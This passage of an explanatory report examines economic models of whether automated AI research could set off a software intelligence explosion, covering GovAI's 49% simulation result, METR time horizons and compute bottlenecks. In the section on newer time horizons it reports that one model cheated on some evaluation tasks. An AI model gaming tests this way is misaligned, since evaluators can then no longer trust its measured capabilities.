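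The model also never reaches full automation, because the human-only share, 1 − α = A^(−μ), keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. An SIE can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough not to hold research back. The advantage of this approach is that researchers can already observe how quickly AI is taking over tasks, while no fully automated laboratory yet exists for them to study.

The model is limited by its assumption that μ stays constant. AI might instead take over the last few tasks all at once, perhaps because they depend on a common skill. With no human-only tasks left, the ceiling would disappear and research capacity would equal AI labour. Under the same growth equation, only the efficiency condition would then remain, which is essentially Forethought's test. Full automation would thus remove one obstacle to an SIE but leave the one that Tadepalli considers more serious. He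 says that studying that situation properly would require a different model.

Alternatively, people might always do a few tasks, for instance because a company requires human approval for certain decisions. Progress could not then accelerate forever, though the limit might be very high. If 1% of tasks stayed human-only, 1,000 researchers could at most do the work of 134 million. Failing the capability condition therefore matters much more in practice if the human-only share gets stuck at 50% than if it gets stuck at 1%.

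### How other models treat the tasks left to humans

Before Tadepalli, Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) explained AI's effect on a research field by the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. These correspond to Tadepalli's α, ν and σ. Tadepalli's contribution is to place them in a feedback loop and derive the condition each must meet for the loop to sustain itself.

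Models of the whole economy differ on how much an explosion would be delayed if people still did a small share of the work. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes only once the last "weak links", the tasks that hold everything else back, no longer depend on people. Economic growth reaches just 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If AI instead makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060.

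*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gets a much faster result. It models several research sectors that benefit from one another's discoveries, and an economy that spends part of its growing output on more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's capability condition. But the simulation doesn't test whether an SIE would happen, because rising output can pay for inputs that stay fixed in an SIE.

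In both Tadepalli's model and Jones and Tonetti's, the human-only share approaches zero as technology explodes. The models differ partly in how long this takes, and the history of the wider economy may be a poor guide to the timing in AI research, which is mostly done on computers.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume that AI labour is plentiful but can make only some of the possible improvements. In their model, these improvements are like apples on a tree. People can pick from the whole tree, while AI agents can reach only the lower branches. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. Agents quickly pick everything left on the lower branches. The remaining 20% of the original apples are all too high for them, so running twice as many agents would not yield any more.

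This resembles the row for 50% automation in Tadepalli's example, where doubling AI labour adds only 3%, but the mechanism is different. AI labour remains useful on Tadepalli's tasks because they recur for as long as research continues, whereas each apple can be picked only once, so each new generation of agents brings a burst of progress followed by a slowdown.

Cunningham and Shetty found signs of this pattern in early 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems had contributed improvements of around 1% each, whereas one new training method devised by people had cut the time by 21%. Better agents will be able to find harder improvements, and the process sustains itself if each improvement they find makes them able to find more than one further improvement. This depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just beyond the agents' current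 abilities. It doesn't depend on efficiency, because the model already assumes enough AI labour to find every improvement the agents are capable of finding. Tadepalli regards the absence of efficiency as the model's main omission.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strongly each part of the loop responds to the one before it, without specifying the tasks. They consider how much more research effort a more capable model provides, how much that effort improves algorithms, and how much those improvements raise capability. If the product of these responses is above one, progress accelerates. This approach needs fewer assumptions about how research works than Tadepalli's, but it requires a direct measurement of how much more productive each new model makes research, while Tadepalli's can use historical data.

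Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would require research productivity to rise by at least 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on a fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported, spread over 16 points of progress. They think the engineers' figure is too high, but also that the gain per point has been increasing.

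Their paper includes another kind of bottleneck that Tadepalli's model lacks. AI might be able to do every task needed to improve one algorithm but be unable to improve another that the system also requires. If each algorithm uses half the compute, reducing the first one's share to almost nothing only halves the total. Progress would then stop until AI could improve the second. They expect AI to help more with making models run faster, where people can check results with little compute, than with designing new architectures, where a proper test takes a lot.

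Cunningham and colleagues also leave the question of research judgement unresolved. They mention a lack of taste as one reason human labour might hold AI research back, but leave modelling it to future work. Cunningham and Shetty point out that the AI Futures Project does model research taste, in both humans and AI, but reduces the state of the software to a single number, so its model cannot distinguish improvements within AI's reach from those beyond it. In a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists behind the recursive self-improvement paper reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

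## How does GovAI arrive at 49%, and what does the number mean?

Nobody can measure the two conditions directly, because the level of AI technology, A, has no natural unit. Tadepalli gets around this by assuming that research effort and technology each grew at a steady rate over the recent past. The growth equation makes the growth rate of technology proportional to R^λ A^(−β). That rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of technology. A, λ and β then cancel out, which leaves ratios of growth rates that researchers can observe:

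r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = g_α / ((1 − σ) g_R)

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research labour, and g_α is the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. This is the simple division of growth rates that Erdil and colleagues warned against.

This section gives growth rates in log points per year, the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year. Doubling in a year is about 0.69 log points, and multiplying by e (about 2.72) is 1.

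The efficiency ratio needs two inputs, and the capability ratio needs four more. Two of those four come from METR's (2026) tests of AI "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with 50% probability.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Meaning of the baseline | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 2.5-fold a year | Weighted average of four estimates |
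| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 2.4-fold a year | Staff numbers at leading AI companies since late 2022 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | Doubling every 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 |
| Software's share of horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | More computing power explains the other 54% | Estimates of algorithmic progress and growth in training compute |
| Task-length tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | Each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining work | Time that people took on METR's tasks |
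| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | Research tasks are complements | Epoch AI's model of economy-wide automation |

### Four estimates of efficiency growth

The efficiency condition depends on how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Only one of Tadepalli's four estimates measures this. The other three concern the cost of training.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Log points a year | Weight | r_E from this estimate alone |
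|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference prices | Cost of reaching a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Language model training | Computing power needed for a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computer vision training | Computing power needed for a fixed performance in image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Scale-independent gains | The part of 2012–2023 training gains that doesn't grow with computing power | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

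The price estimate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues. They tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and concluded that better algorithms cut it 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

GovAI's analysis used open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A software intelligence explosion would depend on the most advanced models, which are mostly closed, and the two groups might improve at different rates. Open developers could progress faster because they can copy methods that closed companies discovered first. But closed companies may have unpublished ways of running models cheaply. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

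Prices are also an indirect measure of efficiency. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Cheaper hardware and changes in pricing explain part of the fall. Developers can also spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing training compute in this way.

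Unlike the price estimate, the training estimates cover about a decade, measure computing power directly and hold performance fixed, but they don't measure the cost of running a model. Tadepalli therefore gives the price estimate half the weight and splits the other half equally among the three training estimates, which produces the baseline of 0.92.

The lowest of the four figures is less than a tenth of any of the others. It comes from another group led by Gundlach, which retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The group accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with computing power contributed 2,700-fold, and the rest contributed only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. If the 2,700-fold gain depended on developers having more chips each year, progress with a fixed supply of chips might be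 closer to this low figure than a one-sixth weight suggests.

At the baseline, r_E is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The condition requires a factor above 2. Because the margin is so small, whether the condition is met depends on how the four estimates of efficiency growth are weighted. Weighting them equally would lower efficiency growth to 0.79 and r_E to 0.92, which fails the condition. Leaving out the scale-independent estimate and splitting its weight between the other two training estimates would raise r_E to about 1.24.

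### How fast did research labour grow?

The denominator is just as debatable. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, and headcount at AI companies more broadly grew by about 0.88. Tadepalli uses the average as the baseline. The top of the range, 1.15, comes from treating computing power for experiments as a research input alongside staff, and it lowers r_E to 0.80. The bottom, 0.64, is simply set the same distance below the baseline, and it raises r_E to 1.44.

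Tadepalli mentions one figure far outside this range. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have been growing by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points, and dividing by that would give an r_E of about 4.4. Using OpenAI's figures alone leaves out universities and smaller firms, which could understate the returns, though the leading companies may do most of the work that matters.

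The data don't cover the same periods either, as Tadepalli acknowledges. The staff figures begin in late 2022, the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and most of the training data are older than both. Research staff probably grew more slowly before ChatGPT. If so, dividing older efficiency gains by recent staff growth also makes r_E too low.

The estimate could also be too high, because the calculation treats human staff as practically the only research input during the measured period. That assumption is becoming less accurate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI assistance. An update using 2026 data would have to count AI labour in the denominator.

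### How time horizons become a share of tasks

There is no public list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead infers the automated share from the length of tasks, in four steps:

1. Rank research tasks by how long a skilled person needs for them.
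2. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
3. Weight tasks by working time, so that an eight-hour task counts eight times as much as a one-hour task. The automated share is then the fraction of all working hours that belongs to tasks within the horizon.
4. Assume that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of length reduces the hours in still longer tasks by the same proportion.

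For any horizon h above a starting length h₀, this gives:

1 − α = F₀ (h/h₀)^(−k)

F₀ is the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than h₀, and the tail index k measures how quickly long tasks become rare. When k is 1.31, doubling the horizon leaves 2^(−1.31), or about 40%, of the human-only work and automates the other 60%.

Tadepalli estimates k from 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Three quarters of these tasks take less than 1.3 hours, but tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the total hours. If AI had a four-hour horizon, people would therefore still have to do 74% of the work. Under the formula, that share would be about 30% with an eight-hour horizon and 12% with a 16-hour horizon.

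Some of the growth in the horizon came from using more chips, which doesn't count towards an SIE. Tadepalli uses a separate estimate that algorithms improved by 1.27 log points a year while training compute grew by 1.50, so software's share is 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 46%. Multiplying k, s and g_h gives a g_α of about 1.16, so software progress alone would cut the human-only share by about 69% a year.

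Dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives an r_C of about 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research output 11-fold. The condition requires only a little more than a twofold rise, which leaves far more room for error in the capability estimate than in the efficiency estimate.

### Fifteen tasks and a sharp boundary

The tail index k needs that wide range because only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and the estimate depends heavily on where the tail is assumed to begin. Starting the tail at one hour gives a k of 0.52 from 27 tasks, and starting it at two hours gives 0.73 from 19. If task lengths followed a Pareto distribution, k would be roughly the same for each starting point. The increase suggests that the longest tasks are rarer in this sample than the formula implies.

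The sample may be the reason. Some of the tests had an eight-hour limit, and none of the human times exceeds 18.5 hours. METR included 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 set but had human timings for only five and estimated the rest. AI research includes projects that last for months. Leaving them out makes long work look rarer than it is, which raises k and makes the capability returns look higher.

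Other data give similar or higher values of k. A study of 246 real programming issues gives 1.87, but researchers had asked the developers to choose issues that would take at most two hours. Work samples from 44 occupations give 1.34, but few of those occupations resemble AI research. If every other input stayed at its baseline, capability would fail the test only if k fell below about 0.38.

The sharp boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do is also unrealistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so length is clearly not the only factor. The lack of a sharp boundary has little effect on Tadepalli's calculation if success rates on tasks of all lengths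 improve together, because the ratio depends only on the horizon's growth. Horizons at 50% and 80% reliability have in fact doubled at the same pace on METR's tasks.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic, because they are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely require anyone to economise on a scarce resource. Witkin also considers the group of human testers whose times set the task lengths small and biased. If the testers were too slow by the same factor on every task, r_C wouldn't change, because doubling every task length changes neither the horizon's growth rate nor k. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, since progress on them may not carry over to realistic ones.

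If σ were zero and the other inputs stayed at their baselines, the capability ratio r_C would still be 1.35. The condition fails only when more than one input has an unfavourable value. For example, with σ at zero and k at 0.52, r_C falls to about 0.53.

### Do newer time horizons change the result?

METR has continued to find rapid growth since the results Tadepalli used. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) uses longer and more open-ended tasks. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The table shows how the choice of trend affects r_C if the other inputs keep their baseline values.

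| Time-horizon trend | Doubling time | g_h | r_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 1.29 | 2.3 |
| Since 2023 (Tadepalli's baseline) | 131 days | 1.93 | 3.45 |
| Since 2024, as measured in January 2026 | 89 days | 2.86 | 5.1 |
| November 2026 update | About 110 days | 2.31 | 4.1 |
| Slowest trend that would meet the condition | About 450 days | 0.56 | 1.0 |

The capability condition holds comfortably on every measured trend, but the measurements have become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.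 METR considered neither figure robust. The longer tasks in the November update address the shortage of hard tests, but many of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates.

The past trend may also have been less steady than it looked, for a statistical reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement could therefore move a model through this whole range quickly, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly half of the doublings between the first version of GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, were below 30 minutes. This probably inflated the growth rate since 2023. The problem is less serious for Tadepalli's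 result because growth has stayed fast at much longer horizons.

The formula greatly overstates how much real research AI can do on its own, judging by work inside an AI company. It implies that, at a 40-hour horizon, people would be needed for less than 4% of AI research. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the company's agents' success rate in October 2026 at 46% for research tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

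Tadepalli needs only the rate of change to be right, not the level, and OpenAI's data are more favourable on the rate. In March, the agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed a larger share of tasks twice as long, so on this evidence the horizon more than doubled in seven months. A doubling time of seven months would give an r_C of about 2.1.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by requiring 80% reliability. At that level, the horizon for real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, though four months is a short period from which to project a trend. A constant gap between tests and real work would leave r_C unchanged,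 but slower growth would reduce it.

The greatest threat to the capability condition is that some research tasks may be hard for reasons mostly unrelated to their length. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement improves much more slowly than coding, the human-only share could level off well above zero while the measured horizon keeps doubling. No value of k in Tadepalli's range allows for that.

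### What the 200,000 draws show

To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli uses a Monte Carlo simulation with 200,000 runs. Each run picks a random value for each of the six inputs from its assigned distribution and calculates the two ratios. An SIE occurs in every run where both ratios exceed one.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an SIE) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
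| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns exceed one in 56% of draws and capability returns in 85%. The median for capability returns is 2.01, well below the baseline of 3.45, because the baseline values of k and σ are in the upper parts of their ranges. The 95% intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so both include values below one.

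Tadepalli then uses a Sobol analysis to find which input would be most worth knowing. The analysis scores each draw as one if it produces an SIE and zero if it doesn't, then calculates how much of the variance in those scores would disappear, on average, if researchers knew one input exactly. Knowing efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance. Knowing research labour growth would remove 11%, the tail index and σ about 2% each, software's share 1%, and time-horizon growth almost nothing. Knowing these last five inputs together, without efficiency growth, would remove 24%.

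The remaining 31% comes from combinations of efficiency growth and the other inputs. For example, an efficiency growth rate of 0.9 meets the condition if research labour grew by 0.7, but not if it grew by 1.1.

None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produces an SIE, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. By contrast, if the capability condition always held, the overall figure would rise only from 49% to 56%, the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition. METR's newer results therefore make little difference to the overall figure.

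The simulation draws the inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated data. But efficiency growth and software's share of horizon growth both depend on how quickly algorithms improve. Tadepalli's baselines use 0.92 for efficiency growth and an algorithmic rate of 1.27 for software's share. If the lowest efficiency estimate, 0.09, were correct for both, software's share would fall to about 6% and r_C to about 0.4, so both conditions would fail.

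Linking the inputs would still have a limited effect on the 49% figure. If 56% of draws meet one condition and 85% meet the other, between 41% and 56% must meet both, however the two conditions are related. A positive link between them would push the share towards 56%.

Tadepalli averages the four estimates of efficiency growth and also averages their individual margins of error, which ignores how far apart the estimates are. The resulting 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes the scale-independent figure of 0.09. This has little effect on the probability of meeting the efficiency condition, which is 56% with Tadepalli's method and would be about 57% if each value were drawn from one of the four sources in proportion to its weight. The choice of weights matters more, since equal weights with the original averaging method would reduce the probability to about 42%.

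### Why 49% isn't the probability of an SIE

Tadepalli sampled from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence, and 49% of the draws produced an SIE. He says this figure is not the chance of an SIE. Some of the distributions' limits come from data, but he chose others for convenience, such as the lower limit for research labour growth. He adds that the data are noisy and come from historical AI development, so they couldn't support a precise probability even if the model were exactly right.

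The figure is close to half because the estimates are close to the threshold. The smaller of the two ratios has a median of 0.99, which Tadepalli regards as no different from 1.07 given the quality of the data. A small change in the inputs therefore moves many draws across the threshold. If the central estimate of efficiency growth were 10% lower, the efficiency condition would hold in about 47% of draws instead of 56%.

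The simulation also varies only the model's inputs, not its structure. It leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of computing power, which would make an SIE less likely, and the possibility that superhuman research judgement multiplies the value of other work, which would make one more likely. Forethought's estimates of 30% to 60%, by contrast, are personal judgements that try to account for such omissions. The similarity between these estimates and GovAI's 49% is weak evidence that either is right.

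Tadepalli puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the likely bottleneck. Efficiency has the lower ratio in 80% of draws, and at the baseline the capability ratio is 3.2 times as large. Comparing the ratios avoids one of the worst measurement problems, because research labour growth is in both denominators and cancels out when one ratio is divided by the other. The finding still depends on the task-length data and on the assumption that AI gets better at judgement as its task horizons lengthen, as it has at coding.

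Better data on efficiency at the leading companies would do most to narrow the range. OpenAI has begun to publish some, showing how the perplexity of its pretraining (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) has improved over time, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Those figures describe frontier models directly, but they concern training rather than the cost of running the models.

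## Could a fixed supply of computing power for experiments prevent it?

AI researchers usually have to train a model to test whether a new idea works. In an SIE, millions of automated researchers would share a fixed stock of chips for these experiments, and most might spend their time waiting.

GovAI's 49% figure does not account for a fixed supply of experiment compute, because Tadepalli models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute that tests their ideas. Forethought's Davidson calls this limit the best objection to an SIE and replies at length in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In Davidson's version of the sceptic's case, good planning can make better use of the chips only up to a point, after which progress depends on how many experiments the chips can run. The sceptic argues that each improvement needs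 more experiments than the last, so progress slows however many researchers there are.

### When would fixed chips stop the acceleration?

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and experiment compute. Tadepalli's σ compares research tasks with one another, whereas this one measures how well extra labour makes up for a shortage of experiments. If K is experiment compute and X is research labour, research effort is:

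R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of computing power in research. The table shows how much faster software would improve if labour grew while K stayed fixed. It assumes labour and computing power have equal weights, and it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
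| 0.5 | 2 times faster | 2 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 0.71 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for labour and physical capital in other industries correspond to a σ of about 0.45 to 0.87. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end an SIE before software became ten times as efficient.

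A speed limit makes research effort constant again, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for progress to keep accelerating, which depends on σ. If σ is above one, Forethought's test applies and r must exceed one. If σ is exactly one, r × (1−γ) must exceed one. If σ is below one, ideas must get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

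Even in the middle case, a software intelligence explosion would be hard to achieve. Ho and Whitfill give computing power a weight of two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. That would lower their central estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and their estimates for other kinds of AI would also fall below one. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for the same problem by much less, lowering their estimate from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three at that step, their final estimate would be well below one.

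Davidson disputes the assumption in these calculations that better software leaves the supply of experiments unchanged. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labour and experiments would then grow at the same rate, so research effort would rise in proportion to efficiency whatever the value of σ.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough. Better software doesn't increase the number of such experiments, because it makes experiments and the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion.

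### Opposite results from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ both ways, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They inferred σ from how strongly companies respond to changes in the price of computing power relative to staff. When computing power becomes relatively cheaper, a company that can easily substitute it for staff should use much more of it per employee.

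In the first version, the input is all research computing power, and σ is 2.58. At that value, a tenfold fall in the price of computing power relative to wages would raise computing power per employee 380-fold. Computing power and labor would therefore be strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips wouldn't stop an SIE.

In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which Whitfill and Wu calculate by dividing research computing power by the computing power used for training. The estimate of σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers has no effect without more near-frontier experiments.

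The two versions give different results because the price of computation and the price of a frontier experiment moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computation became far cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of research costs rose, as would happen if they could replace staff with computing power. But training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure, companies were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that was becoming more expensive relative to wages, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

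Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ with all research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped with research | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
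| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 falls below the threshold of one. The gap is only about one standard error, so it doesn't overturn the main estimate, but it shows that the result depends partly on how one prices a chip.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt the first version. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation shouldn't change σ, but adding it lowers σ from 2.58 to about zero.

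But the second version has worse data. Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the input whose effect they want to measure. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly.

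Neither number is strong evidence about σ. The more useful result is that the answer depends on whether researchers need large experiments, and that depends more on algorithms than on prices.

### Algorithms that work better at larger scale

Large experiments matter most if algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with the computing power used. The main example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. Many earlier language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory) design, which reads text in order and keeps a limited memory of what came before. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly.

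Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 26 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the largest models of 2025 gives an 846-fold gain in efficiency from switching to an early kind of transformer. The measured benefit of the same invention therefore rises as developers buy more chips.

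The second large scale-dependent gain came from a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Developers following the older rule made their models too large and trained them on too little data. Correcting this improved training efficiency almost tenfold at the scale of the 2025 frontier, but very little in some much smaller runs.

Most of the other changes the group tested had small benefits that didn't depend on scale. Their combined effect was also smaller than their separate effects suggested. If the individual gains multiplied, undoing four later improvements to the transformer should have made it 3.4 times less efficient, but it became only 1.3 times less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T, which makes the modern engine look like a bigger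 advance than it was.

Tadepalli's lowest estimate of efficiency growth comes from this paper. A revised version reduces the total gain for 2012 to 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold, and the scale-dependent part from 2,700-fold to 1,309-fold. The part that doesn't depend on scale is still about 2.6-fold, so Tadepalli's estimate doesn't change.

The totals are very uncertain because they extrapolate from these experiments to the largest 2025 models, which used about a million times as much computing power. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the gap. But scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across these cases.

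An earlier statistical analysis of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), reached a different conclusion. It tested whether newer algorithms changed how quickly performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible. However, newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate the effects of time and computing power in historical data. Controlled experiments avoid that problem, but only at small sizes. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago's XLab combined a literature review with small tests and also found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

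Mixture-of-experts designs may strengthen the case. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them, so a model can be very large without running in full for every word. Gundlach and colleagues count this as a fixed twofold gain. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), Tillman cites later work that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and other work that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but in both the gain grows with scale.

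### How much progress would remain with fixed chips?

Tillman uses the transformer results to calculate how much efficiency would have improved if computing power had never grown. Measured efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. If every training run had been held at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

This is a large reduction, but Forethought had already allowed for one of about the same size. Davidson and Houlden cut r from 3 to 1.7 because an SIE would have no new scales of hardware to exploit. A bigger problem for Forethought is that the 13-month figure still depends almost entirely on one invention, the transformer. The changes that didn't depend on scale produced a 2.6-fold gain over eleven years, or one doubling about every eight years. Steady progress on a fixed supply of chips would therefore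 require automated researchers to keep making discoveries as important as the transformer.

Tillman thinks scale-dependence could also make an SIE more likely. Each increase in computing power may open up algorithms that weren't worth using before. If developers first build enough chips for training runs of 10^32 operations, an SIE that starts then could find many improvements that nobody could have found at 10^27. The evidence that past progress depended on scale also makes the past a less reliable guide to how much those improvements would be worth. This is possible, but there is no data on algorithms that only work at scales nobody has reached, whereas the slower progress at a fixed scale follows from measurements.

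Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some earlier analyses of an SIE used estimates of software progress that were too low, which made an explosion look less likely. They also ignored the compute bottleneck that scale-dependent algorithms create, which made it look more likely.

All these measurements concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from later training, in which models practise reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Tillman suspects that the benefit of this training also depends on scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, and small models reach a plateau much earlier. Nobody has measured how the benefit changes with computing power.

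### Could automated researchers manage with small experiments?

Davidson's reply about experiments needing less compute works well for ideas that researchers can test at a fixed level of capability. For instance, testing a better way to fix bugs in a training program may not require a larger model each time. The reply is weaker for algorithms whose value depends on the size of the model. Researchers trying to improve the next frontier model may draw the wrong conclusion about such an algorithm if they only repeat last year's experiment with less compute.

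Davidson also points to the past ten years, when the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Software progress didn't slow down, as it should have if these experiments were a serious bottleneck.

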